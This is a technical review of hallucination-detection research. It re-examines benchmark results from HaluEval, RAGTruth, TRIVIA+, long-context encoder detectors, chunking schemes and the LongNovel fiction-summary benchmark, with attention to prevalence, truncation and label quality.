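Every detector's F1 is above 0.8 on HaluEval and below 0.7 on the natural errors, and Chen and colleagues conclude that injected errors are easier to detect. But F1 also depends on prevalence, and half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, compared with about 18% of RAGTruth's test answers and 35% of TRIVIA+'s. The judge's AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, is slightly higher on RAGTruth than on HaluEval. So the injected errors were no easier for the judge to detect than RAGTruth's natural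 ones, and the difference in its F1 comes from prevalence.

The fine-tuned detector does better on HaluEval, where its AUROC is 0.999, than elsewhere, where it falls to 0.871 and 0.777. This suggests that HaluEval's errors aren't especially obvious to a reader but have something in common that a detector can learn in training. HaluEval also has more training data than TRIVIA+, which has fewer than 2,600 training answers. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, found that a detector trained on 2,100 HaluEval examples learned nothing, while one trained on 5,300 had an F1 of 0.70. The amount of data could therefore explain part of the gap between HaluEval and TRIVIA+.

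Chundru and Biswas also provide the best evidence that a detector can succeed on HaluEval without checking the source. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a fairly small network, on all three tasks and then removed the source from the test inputs.

| HaluEval task | F1 with the source | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Summarization | 0.96 | 0.73 |

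Chundru and Biswas interpret the overall fall from 0.91 to 0.82 as confirmation that their detector reasons about whether the source entails the response. Only the results on summaries support this interpretation. On questions, the detector's F1 barely falls, so its score of 0.97 is very weak evidence that it can check grounding. A detector trained without the source might score even higher than 0.96.

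They suggest that wrong answers contain implausible names or numbers. Length is another possible clue, as *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer than correct ones. In a separate set of 15,443 answer pairs about financial filings, *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) counts an average of 76.5 words in hallucinated answers and 35.0 in faithful ones. The extra length isn't purely a by-product of injecting errors, since *The Illusion of Progress* finds the same tendency in answers that Mistral wrote without being told to make mistakes.

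The DeBERTa detector had an AUROC of 0.977 across HaluEval but only 0.515 on 106 biomedical claims from the SciFact dataset, where it flagged nearly everything. The detector may have learned what ChatGPT's wrong answers look like, but the change of domain could also explain the drop.

### Evidence that training on injected errors can work

Researchers still have good reasons to inject errors. Natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label, according to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026). Detectors trained on injected errors also find some natural ones.

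*HalluPeer* (2026) offers the most direct test. It trained a detector on errors that a model had injected into peer reviews for one machine-learning conference, then ran it on 1,161 real reviews from another, where people had found 20 genuine hallucinations. The detector caught all 20, but its false-alarm rate of 22.1% implies about 250 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags were correct. With just 20 cases, its true recall could plausibly be as low as 85%.

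*Lost in Speech* (2026) tests whether detectors respond to errors or to machine-written style. Two detectors trained on synthetic errors in Russian and Kazakh did as well or better on real-world items. But when the researchers had truthful Russian articles rewritten with every fact preserved, one detector flagged 100% of them, up from 35% before the rewriting. The other flagged 59% of the rewritten articles and 89% of the synthetic hallucinations, so it was responding to errors as well as style.

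Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together, and that scores from two benchmarks are comparable only if the data, labels and metrics are similar enough. On this view, a score of 0.996 on HaluEval validly measures how well a detector recognises HaluEval's errors, but should not be read as predicting how well it will recognise natural errors.

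### Why SelfCheckGPT's results vary

Manakul and colleagues originally tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, in which 73% of the 1,908 sentences contained inaccuracies. They found that it detected the inaccurate sentences better than methods based on token probabilities.

Chen and colleagues used it differently, comparing each response with three new answers instead of 20 and generating them with GPT-4-mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not the model that wrote the response. This tests whether another model would give the same answer, which works reasonably well for questions with one short answer. RAGTruth's questions are more open-ended, and two good answers may include different details. On RAGTruth, the GPT-4-mini version caught 94% of hallucinated answers, but its precision was 0.21, barely above the 0.18 that flagging every answer would give.

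This variant uses an entailment model to estimate whether a new answer contradicts a sentence. With $z_c$ and $z_e$ as the model's raw scores for contradiction and entailment, the estimate is

$$\frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_c}+e^{z_e}}.$$

The formula leaves out the entailment model's third option, "neutral". If the new answers don't mention a claim, the result depends on two scores that may both be low, so it is not very informative. This may be why the GPT-4-mini version caught 87% of TRIVIA+'s contradicted answers but only 59% of those with unmentioned content.

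The other detectors showed no significant difference between the two types, but the published percentages imply that only 27 of the 224 hallucinated test answers were the "not mentioned" type, which is too few to rule out a difference. TRIVIA+ therefore mostly tests contradictions, while baseless details are more common in RAGTruth.

### Does performance fall with length?

Chen and colleagues divided TRIVIA+ by source length and found that every detector had a lower F1 on sources over 5,000 characters. The prevalence of hallucinations also falls with length, from 40.0% for the shortest sources to 36.6% and then 27.8% for the longest. The last column below estimates how much this alone would lower F1, assuming each detector's recall and false-alarm rate stayed at their overall values.

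| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000–5,000 | Over 5,000 | Fall, short to long | Fall expected from prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.506 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Prompted judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
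| Judge with three examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Judge with an optimised prompt | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.535 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Prevalence can account for the prompted judge's entire fall in F1, so there is no clear evidence that longer sources made it worse at checking answers. For both the fine-tuned model and SelfCheckGPT, prevalence leaves more than 0.08 of the fall unexplained. The calculation is somewhat uncertain because the prevalence figures cover all 3,224 answers (although the paper attributes them to the test split), while the F1 scores cover only the 645 test answers. If the test set has the same share of long sources, about 200 of its answers have them, and an F1 on these answers has a standard error of about 0.05.

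The remaining fall may not be due to length either. The researchers dropped the longest 16% of training examples when they fine-tuned Mistral, so it was trained on few very long sources. They also chose one threshold for it, and one for each version of SelfCheckGPT, to maximise F1 on the whole test set. A threshold that suits short and medium sources may not suit long ones. The study doesn't report AUROC by length, which would help to separate poor ranking from a poor threshold. The human labels may also be less accurate for long sources, which would lower every detector's score.

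The mix of source datasets probably also changes with length. Hallucination rates range from 14% for CovidQA and 18% for MS MARCO to 50% for DROP, which supplies 42% of the answers and 60% of the hallucinations. DROP's sources are single paragraphs, so they are probably rare among the long sources. Comparing short sources with long ones could therefore partly mean comparing arithmetic questions with web searches. Chen and colleagues don't break down the data by both dataset and length, so we can't check this.

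*FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of summaries, shows a similar pattern to TRIVIA+. For most generators, the share of unwanted hallucinations falls as passages get longer. Studies that report F1 by length should therefore report prevalence by length too.

### ReDeEP's drop and the answers it couldn't process

Chen and colleagues also tested ReDeEP, which uses a model's attention and feedforward blocks to score a response. With Llama 2 7B, its F1 was 0.630 on RAGTruth and 0.535 on TRIVIA+. With the 13B version, its F1 was 0.612 on RAGTruth and 0.531 on TRIVIA+. Flagging every response on TRIVIA+ would give an F1 of 0.52.

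Memory is part of the problem, because ReDeEP stores full attention matrices, which grow with the square of the input length. On a graphics card with 95 GB of memory, 14% of TRIVIA+'s test answers were too long for the 7B model and 22% for the 13B model. The researchers gave these answers a default score of 0.5.

The default scores probably don't explain the whole drop. ReDeEP's AUROC with the 7B model is 0.737 on RAGTruth and 0.593 on TRIVIA+. If comparisons involving an unprocessed answer were right half the time, its AUROC on the processed answers would be about 0.63. That is well below 0.737 but close to the 0.636 that Dubanowska and colleagues measured on RAGTruth's question answering alone. Differences between tasks raise ReDeEP's pooled RAGTruth score, and TRIVIA+ contains only question answering. The drop may therefore come more from the absence of those differences than from any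 added difficulty.

TRIVIA+ also has a shortcut. A rule that flags every DROP answer and no others would have an AUROC of 0.64 across the whole dataset, higher than ReDeEP's with either model.

### When a language model writes the labels

Chen and colleagues also scored the detectors against labels from a prompted language model. These labels match the human ones for 74.9% of answers.

| Detector | F1, human labels | F1, model labels | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, model labels |
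|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.738 | 0.930 |
| Judge with an optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.718 | 0.913 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.757 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.727 | 0.685 |

The model labels are probably the plain judge's own verdicts, because 74.9% is also that judge's accuracy and the study gives no score for it against those labels. The other two judges use the same model with modified prompts, so their much higher scores against the model labels, such as 0.93, mostly reflect the model's consistency across prompts.

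SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model also gain in F1, but their accuracy falls. Based on its precision and recall, the plain judge flagged about 47% of answers, while people labelled 35% as hallucinated. Raising the prevalence from 35% to 47% lifts the F1 of flagging every answer from 0.52 to 0.64, which can explain the smaller gains of SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model. The real inflation is confined to detectors built on the model that produced the labels. OpenHalDet and RAGBench take their labels from GPT models, so they could favour judges built on those models in the same way.

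Training on noisy labels had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on four noisy versions of the training labels and tested it on clean labels. One version used the language model's labels, two used labels from annotators who had disagreed with the majority, and the fourth had randomly flipped labels. They describe all four as having 15% noise, although the language model's labels are wrong for about 25% of answers.

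| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| From a language model | 0.643 | 0.701 |
| From one or more dissenting annotators | 0.638 | 0.698 |
| Dissenting labels chosen at random | 0.632 | 0.684 |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 0.732 |

The paper's introduction states that realistic noise, which depends on the example, hinders detection significantly, "as opposed to random" noise, but its results section reports no significant difference between the two. The F1 scores support the results section, since random flips gave the lowest F1. Accuracy partly supports the introduction, because it fell under all three realistic kinds of noise but not under random flips. With 645 test answers, though, each F1 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the study can't establish which kind of noise does more harm.

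## Long documents and small detectors: cutting, splitting or reading the whole

Most sources in TRIVIA+ are about two pages or shorter, but companies often want to check answers against much longer documents. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives lengths of 15,000 to 30,000 tokens for contracts, 20,000 to 50,000 for clinical trial reports, and more than 100,000 for some regulatory filings. Large language models can process documents this long, but running one on every answer is slow and expensive. Many RAG systems therefore use detectors built on small encoder networks such as BERT and ModernBERT.

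An encoder's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can accept at once. One reason for the limit is that attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input length. Another is that encoders learn to handle positions only up to the length used in training, 512 tokens for BERT and 8,192 for ModernBERT. Kovács and Recski used only half of ModernBERT's window for LettuceDetect.

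Developers have three ways around this limit. They can truncate the source and hope that the relevant evidence is in the part they keep. They can split the source into chunks, check the response against each chunk and combine the verdicts. Or they can extend the encoder's window so that the whole document fits.

Truncation can keep selected sentences instead of the first pages. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022) adapted detectors with a 512-token limit by replacing each long document with sentences extracted from it. The detector's verdict then depends on whether the extract includes the sentences needed to check the summary.

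### A token classifier with a 32,000-token window

In March 2026, Liu, He and colleagues extended the context window of the smaller ModernBERT model (149 million parameters) from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens, then trained it as a token classifier, like LettuceDetect.

Before attention compares two tokens, ModernBERT encodes their positions by splitting each token's vector into pairs of numbers and rotating pair $i$ by the angle $m\theta_i$, where $m$ is the token's position and $\theta_i$ is a fixed speed that differs between pairs. The comparison between tokens at positions $m$ and $n$ then depends on the distance between them, through the angles $(m-n)\theta_i$. Fast pairs turn many times within 8,192 tokens, so greater distances produce no new angles, but slow pairs complete only part of a turn, so greater distances produce angles that never occurred in training.

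The researchers used an existing method called YaRN, which slows down the slow pairs by the extension factor $s$, here 4:

$$\theta_i'=\theta_i/s.$$

If a pair turns 0.01 degrees per token, it turns 82 degrees over 8,192 tokens and 328 degrees over 32,768. At a quarter of the speed, it turns 82 degrees over 32,768 tokens, which is within the range covered in training.

This makes long inputs possible, but the model still has to learn to use distant text. Encoders learn by filling in masked words, and neighbouring words are often enough to guess the answer. Liu, He and colleagues therefore added masks that make the model use much earlier text. If a word appears in both halves of a long text, they mask it in the second half. In their example, a text names the space shuttle *Discovery* near the beginning, and the shuttle's name is masked thousands of tokens later. They also choose a few early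 words as anchors and mask those words when they appear again.

Further training can also erase what a model already does well. To limit this, the researchers added a penalty called elastic weight consolidation to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{masking}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_i^{*})^2.$$

Here $w_i^{*}$ is the original value of weight $i$, and $F_i$ estimates how strongly the model's predictions depend on that weight. The penalty for changing a weight is larger when $F_i$ is larger. Training used $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and a single pass through the data.

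The developers trained the detection stage on RAGTruth and 3,500 machine-written descriptions of structured data. RAGTruth's inputs are all short, and the model card, *ModernBERT-base-32k Hallucination Detector*, gives a maximum length of 8,192 for this stage. So the detector learned to recognise hallucinations from inputs much shorter than those in the long-document test.

That test has 337 responses about stories, articles and government reports of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, averaging about 17,500. A language model wrote the responses, and the researchers prompted it to inject hallucinated spans into half of them. The labels are automatic. The comparison model, which the model card identifies as LettuceDetect, ran with an 8,000-token window.

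| | 32,000-token detector | 8,000-token detector |
|---|---|---|
| Examples truncated | 0 of 337 | 320 of 337 |
| Recall | 0.547 | 0.056 |
| F1 | 0.499 | 0.101 |
| Precision, calculated from recall and F1 | 0.46 | about 0.5 |

On RAGTruth's short inputs, the new detector has a token-level F1 of 0.534, compared with 0.616 for the larger LettuceDetect. Part of this gap comes from model size, because the larger LettuceDetect has more than twice as many parameters. The version of LettuceDetect that matches the new detector in size has a token-level F1 of 0.563. At the response level, the new detector's F1 is 0.770, slightly above the 0.761 of that smaller version. The longer window therefore seems to cost about 0.03 in marking the right tokens and nothing in classifying responses. (The stated total of 21,290 training examples would include RAGTruth's test set, but these scores are too ordinary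 to suggest that the detector really trained on it.)

The detector is also fast, processing a 24,000-token input in 63 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, or in 47 milliseconds if it stops after 16 of its 22 layers.

### Did truncation remove the response?

Liu, He and colleagues attribute the recall of 0.06 to lost evidence, since cutting a 15,000-token document to 8,000 tokens removes about half of it. But losing evidence shouldn't make a detector miss hallucinations. An invented claim has no support anywhere in the document, so cutting the document can't make it look better supported. A true claim whose evidence was cut should look invented, so truncation should cause false alarms, which lower precision and leave recall high. Instead, recall was close to zero and precision was about the same as the new detector's.

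A better explanation is that truncation removed the responses. The input contains the source, question and response, in that order. If the software cut the end of the input, a source of more than 8,000 tokens would have filled the window and left no response tokens to flag. The paper doesn't state which end the software cut, so this explanation is unconfirmed. The example code on the model card joins the three parts into one string and truncates it, which by default removes the end. The card also shows a second way to run the detector, which passes the response separately and might keep it from being cut.

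The numbers fit this explanation. Only 17 of the 337 examples (5%) fitted in the 8,000-token detector's window, and its recall was 5.6%. The paper doesn't specify whether recall counts tokens or whole responses. If it counts responses, the published figures closely match a total of 161 hallucinated responses, of which the 32,000-token detector caught 88 and the 8,000-token detector caught 9. The 8,000-token detector would have flagged 17 or 18 responses in total, about as many as fitted in its window.

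This match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the new detector's result is poor too, because it would have flagged 104 of the 176 faithful responses (59%) and 55% of the hallucinated ones. That is no better than guessing, and flagging every response would raise F1 from 0.50 to 0.65. If recall counts tokens, the result is much better. Hallucinated tokens are probably a small share of all tokens, so a precision of 0.46 would be far above chance.

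Another experiment in the same paper also casts doubt on the headline result. Liu, He and colleagues tested how far back the extended encoder could look to recover a masked word. With ordinary masking, accuracy dropped sharply beyond 1,000 tokens. The look-far masks and the penalty raised the reliable range to about 2,000 tokens, but both versions struggled at 4,000 or more. When a response follows a 17,500-token source, only about 23% of the source is within 4,000 tokens of the response. If the evidence is equally likely to be anywhere in the source, the detector can't reliably reach most of it.

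An 8,000-token window that kept the response would already cover the distance over which the encoder works well, so extending it to 32,000 tokens should have made a modest difference rather than a ninefold one. Checking a claim may need less precise information than recovering an exact word, so the detector's useful range could be longer than this experiment suggests. But the detector was trained on short inputs, so little in its training would have produced a longer range.

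A few baselines that need little compute would settle this. The researchers could give the 8,000-token detector a shortened source with the complete response, or one chunk of the source at a time. They could also run both detectors on the responses alone, since a detector may recognise injected errors without any source, as one did on HaluEval's questions. The paper argues that chunking often fails on real documents but doesn't test this. It also reports that the new detector's advantage grows with document length but doesn't give scores by length.

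### Starting from a model with a longer window

Kovács and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter generative model as a detector on equally long inputs, so they did not need to extend an encoder's input limit. For comparison, they trained a 307-million-parameter encoder on the same data, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The generative model's span-level F1 was 0.689 on the whole test set, compared with 0.642 for the encoder. On code, the generative model scored 0.602 and the encoder 0.508.

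We can't attribute this lead to the longer context window alone, because the generative model is also more than six times as large. It also leads on RAGTruth (0.574 against 0.528), where every input fits in both models' context windows. Testing the same model with its input limited to 8,192 tokens would show how much the extra length contributes.

### Encoding each chunk separately

In *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) kept a short-window encoder and trained a network to combine its outputs. Their detector divides the source into up to 32 chunks and the response into up to 8, each 256 tokens long. RoBERTa-large, an encoder similar to BERT, turns each chunk into one vector. A new attention layer then compares the vectors, and a final layer produces one verdict for the whole response.

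This takes much less computation than full attention. Within the chunks, the encoder makes $40\times256^2$ comparisons, or about 2.6 million, per attention layer, while a single input of 10,240 tokens would need 105 million. However, no word in the response is ever compared directly with a word in the source. If the summary changes one date, the detector can catch the error only if the difference remains after 256 tokens are compressed into one vector.

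The researchers built their dataset from BookSum, a collection of book chapters with summaries by experts. The chapters average 5,101 tokens and the summaries 505. In about half of the summaries, GPT-4o either added a sentence with made-up information or rewrote one sentence to contradict the original. The test set has 950 summaries, 52% of them with an injected error.

Liu, Halder and colleagues considered it too expensive to have people check the data against the chapters. Instead, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict a text more easily. It fell slightly after the injections, from 18.52 to 18.26, which they took as a sign of quality. But perplexity measures fluency, not whether the labels are right. A fall could even mean that the injected sentences have a recognisable machine style.

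The paper's examples raise further doubts. One altered summary of a chapter from Machiavelli's *The Prince* calls mercenaries "essential" and then, two sentences later, unreliable. A reader could spot that contradiction without the chapter. The original summary also wrongly claims that Philip of Macedonia defeated Carthage. In the chapter, Philip takes away the liberty of Thebes, and Carthage's own mercenaries turn against it. Some of the supposedly clean summaries therefore probably contain hallucinations too.

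| Detector | Precision | Recall | Summaries per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer, an encoder for long texts, fine-tuned | 0.479 | 0.875 | 18.2 |
| AlignScore, an entailment verifier | 0.501 | 0.600 | 1.4 |
| RefChecker, which checks claims one by one | 0.521 | 0.512 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.531 | 0.787 | 0.8 |
| The new detector | 0.545 | 0.732 | 18.6 |

The new detector is over 20 times as fast as the prompted judge, but its precision and recall give an F1 of 0.62, lower than the 0.68 that flagging every summary would give. It looks clearly better on balanced accuracy, for which the paper reports 0.672 for the new detector, 0.574 for the judge and 0.540 for RefChecker.

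These figures are inconsistent. If 52% of summaries are in the positive class, the new detector's precision and recall imply a balanced accuracy of only 0.53. If the paper treated faithful summaries as positive, the share is 48% and the implied balanced accuracy is 0.58. That second assumption closely reproduces the published balanced accuracies of the judge and RefChecker, but not the new detector's 0.672. On a set this evenly balanced, 0.672 would also require a Matthews correlation, a measure of agreement between verdicts and labels, of at least 0.34, but the detector's published correlation is 0.26. The researchers may have used different thresholds for different metrics, but the size of the detector's advantage remains unclear.

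The new detector also has an advantage because it was trained on 1,000 summaries with the same kind of injected error, while the judge and RefChecker had no such training. Longformer was trained this way too and still performed at about chance, so the comparison with Longformer is better evidence that encoding the chunks separately helps.

### Combining the verdicts

Most chunking methods combine their results with a fixed rule rather than a learned one, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the detector.

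Splitting the response lets false alarms accumulate, just as checking it sentence by sentence does. If a faithful summary has 12 parts, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, and passes only when every part passes, the chance that it fails is

$$1-0.95^{12}=0.46.$$

To reject only 5% of faithful summaries, the detector could wrongly flag at most 0.43% of parts. Its errors in the same summary probably aren't independent, since a confusing source can cause several at once. Clustered errors affect fewer summaries, so the true rejection rate would be between 5% and 46%.

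Splitting the source can have the opposite effect, because every extra chunk is another chance to find support by mistake. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) cuts documents into chunks of 15 sentences, retrieves the five that best match a claim, and accepts the claim if any source supports it. If a verifier wrongly finds support in 1% of chunks, an unsupported claim has a 5% chance of passing after five chunks and a 27% chance after 31, again assuming independence. Checking only five chunks reduces this risk, but the search may miss the relevant one.

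*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) combines both kinds of splitting. A language model breaks the response into short claims. The detector then divides the source five times, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, for a total of 31. For each chunk, an entailment model estimates the probability that it supports the claim and the probability that it contradicts it. The claim's score is the highest support probability among the 31 chunks minus the highest contradiction probability among them. The detector flags the whole response if any claim scores zero or less.

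This rule can reject a well-supported claim. If one chunk supports it with a probability of 0.9, and a chunk about a different year seems to contradict it with a probability of 0.95, the score is −0.05 and the response fails. Oukelmoun and colleagues accept this risk because they designed the detector for audits, where one false statement can invalidate a document. Their main test uses news articles of 700 to 800 words. The number of chunks stays the same for longer documents, so the chunks grow. In a 17,500-token document, even the smallest chunks would be about 1,100 tokens.

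Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, average sentence scores over the whole summary. For each summary sentence, they retrieve the most similar source sentences with the text around them and keep the best score. Averaging reduces the effect of a false alarm on one sentence, but also that of a real error. If 11 sentences score 1 and an invented one scores 0, the summary still gets 0.92.

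They tested six detectors this way on science fiction, human-rights judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o rewrote the summaries in seven ways meant to preserve their factual accuracy, such as paraphrasing them or replacing words with synonyms, so the scores should have stayed about the same. All six detectors' scores changed somewhat. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck was among the most stable, but it had trouble with rewrites that used a logically equivalent negation, especially in the legal texts. The experiment measures consistency, not accuracy, so a detector that gave every summary the same score would get a perfect result.

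### Evidence in more than one chunk

When a detector checks each chunk separately, no fixed rule can recover evidence that is split between chunks. For example, section 4 of a contract might let the customer leave with 30 days' notice, while section 19, in another chunk, suspends that right for the first two years. A response that tells a new customer they can leave with 30 days' notice is wrong, but section 4 appears to support it, so it passes if one supporting chunk is enough. The detector may also flag a response that correctly says the right begins in the third year, because neither section is sufficient on its own.

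Overlapping chunks help only if the two statements are close together. Mujahid and colleagues found that retrieving more text around each match made scores more stable in some domains but not in all. The detectors were also less reliable on claims that resembled many parts of the source, as often happens when one summary sentence condenses a long passage.

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) adds a second stage for such cases. A prompted judge first checks each claim against overlapping chunks. If no chunk settles the claim, the judge checks the full text before deciding whether the claim is unsupported. This avoids some of the false alarms that chunking causes, but it requires a judge that can read the whole document, which small detectors can't do.

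## LongNovel: checking summaries of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens

A large language model can read a whole novel without truncating or splitting it, but it may still judge a summary poorly after reading that much text. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark released in August, tests models as judges of summaries of Chinese and English fiction. The source texts are about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens long.

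### How the researchers built the test set

The sources come from 29 Chinese novels and BookSum's English chapters. The researchers joined consecutive chapters until the text reached the target length. Each chapter already had a human-written summary, and Gemini 3 Pro condensed the joined summaries to 900 to 1,500 words, with more words for longer sources. Most of the faithful examples are these condensed summaries.

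The hallucinated examples come from two methods. In the first, GLM-4-9B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o summarised the text without being told to make mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the summary's consistency from 0 to 5, and Gemini 3 Flash made the final decision. In the second, language models rewrote human summaries to inject one of eight types of error: wrong entities, wrong numbers, wrong relationships between characters, reversed statements, altered events, events in the wrong order, false causes and invented events.

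Some errors are hard to find without following the story across chapters. In one summary, a character called Su Qin kneels at his master's grave for 3,000 years. In the novel, an unnamed narrator does this, and Su Qin first appears in a later chapter.

The test set has 600 summaries, half of them hallucinated. There are 200 at each of the two shorter lengths and 100 at each of the two longer ones. Summaries that score 0 to 2 count as hallucinated. A score of 3 allows for generalised details, changes in tone and simplified causes, so this rule is more lenient than the one used for RAGTruth's corrected labels.

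Two annotators checked only 204 of the 600 summaries. Their agreement was 0.902, but they saw each hallucinated summary next to a faithful one, which is easier than judging a summary on its own. Most of the other labels depend on the error injection or on the verdicts of three models, so a judge's score partly measures how well it agrees with those models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the judges tested, also wrote some of the injected errors.

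### Scores by length

Each judge received the full text, then the summary, and had to return a score from 0 to 5 with reasons. The table shows balanced accuracy, with the 95% confidence intervals that the paper gives for commercial models.

| Judge | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 | Interval at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.75–0.90 |
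| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.65–0.82 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0.775 | 0.735 | 0.640 | 0.680 | 0.61–0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.58–0.76 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.60–0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.597 | 0.580 | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.588 | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.517 | – |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.420 | 0.310 | – |
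| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.077 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – |

*LongNovel* reports that judges' scores tend to fall as length increases. Most judges have a lower score at 100,000 tokens than at 16,000, but DeepSeek-v4-flash has a higher one and Qwen3-32B's score barely changes.

With so few summaries, most of these changes could be due to chance. Claude's fall of 0.085 is about 1.5 standard errors, DeepSeek-v4-flash's rise of 0.045 is about one, and DeepSeek-r1's fall of 0.095 is slightly more than two. The differences between judges are clearer. At 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v4-flash leads Claude by 0.16 on the same summaries, or about 2.7 standard errors.

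Summary length and the origin of the errors also change with source length. The summaries of the longest sources are about two-thirds longer than those of the shortest, so they contain more claims to check. If all the condensed human summaries count as faithful, the published counts imply that the errors are natural in 39% of the hallucinated summaries at 32,000 tokens and 60% at 100,000. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers could pair each summary with both a short excerpt containing all its evidence and a longer passage that includes the excerpt.

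The test set is about half Chinese and half English at every length, but the paper doesn't report scores by language. The results therefore can't show whether long sources are a bigger problem in one language than the other.

### Two judges with the same score

Balanced accuracy hides large differences in how the judges fail.

| Judge | Hallucinated summaries caught, 16,000 | 100,000 | Faithful summaries misjudged, 16,000 | 100,000 |
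|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 73% | 82% | 16% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 77% | 78% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 68% | 24% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 58% | 36% | 7% | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20% | 33% | 2% | 30% |

Claude and DeepSeek-v3 both score 0.670 at 100,000 tokens. Claude catches about two-thirds of the hallucinated summaries but also rejects a third of the faithful ones. DeepSeek-v3 accepts most summaries, including 64% of the hallucinated ones. As the source gets longer, DeepSeek-v3 misses more hallucinated summaries, while GPT-5.2 mainly rejects more faithful ones.

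These differences could come from the fixed cut-off between 2 and 3. AUROC would help test this, but the researchers report only balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation.

Which judge is best also depends on how common hallucinations are. If 10% of summaries contained one, about 36% of DeepSeek-v4-flash's flags at 100,000 tokens would be correct, compared with about 67% of DeepSeek-v3's. The 67% figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm among 50 faithful summaries.

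### Scores below 0.5

Llama 3.1 8B had a balanced accuracy of 0.000 because it gave no usable answers, and the researchers count a response without a valid score as wrong, whichever class the summary belongs to. They read all of Llama's invalid responses and found that it had either repeated itself or written a new summary of the novel. Claude also wrote a plot synopsis instead of a verdict on at least one text of 100,000 tokens.

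The published score therefore combines two abilities. If a share $v$ of responses contain a valid verdict, and this share is the same for faithful and hallucinated summaries, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=v\,a,$$

where $a$ is the balanced accuracy of the valid verdicts. If Llama's valid verdicts at 32,000 tokens were no better than guesses ($a=0.5$), its score of 0.077 would mean that about 15% of its responses were valid. A judge that gave excellent verdicts half the time and none the other half would also score below 0.5. Reporting $v$ separately would show which problem a model has.

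MiniCheck's results should also be read with caution. At 16,000 tokens it accepted 98% of both the faithful and the hallucinated summaries, although it had flagged nearly every summary of HalluMix's government reports. The only zero-shot procedure in *LongNovel* has the model score the whole summary from 0 to 5. If the researchers used it for MiniCheck, they tested MiniCheck on a task it wasn't trained for, since it normally gives a yes-or-no verdict on one sentence at a time.

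### Which errors the judges miss

The researchers also checked whether each judge's explanation identified the actual error. GPT-5.2 found 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the events in the wrong order. Claude did best on altered events, at 79%. Errors in order and cause were the hardest for most judges. Every event in a summary with these errors may appear in the novel, so a judge that only looks up each event can miss the error.

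The paper's examples show several ways in which judges fail:

- DeepSeek-v4-flash missed a wrong number when the novel contained a similar one. An emperor leads 40,000 troops against a rebellion and sends 70,000 elsewhere. The summary gives 70,000 for the rebellion, and the judge gave it full marks.
- Qwen3-32B overlooked a supernatural talent that the summary assigned to the wrong character.
- GLM-4-9B rejected a faithful summary and proposed "corrections" identical to the original wording.
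- Claude treated harmless paraphrases as errors.
- Qwen3-8B listed several errors in its explanation, then gave a score of 3, which counts as faithful.

Only the first two are failures to find or connect evidence. Consistent scoring would fix the last one without any improvement in reading. The paper doesn't report how often each failure occurs, so we can't tell how much improving the instructions alone would help.

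### Fine-tuning on texts of up to 32,000 tokens

*LongNovel* includes 5,354 training examples, all with sources of about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. The researchers fine-tuned three models on them and tested the models at all four lengths. They also trained versions on only the examples from the first method, in which models wrote their own summaries.

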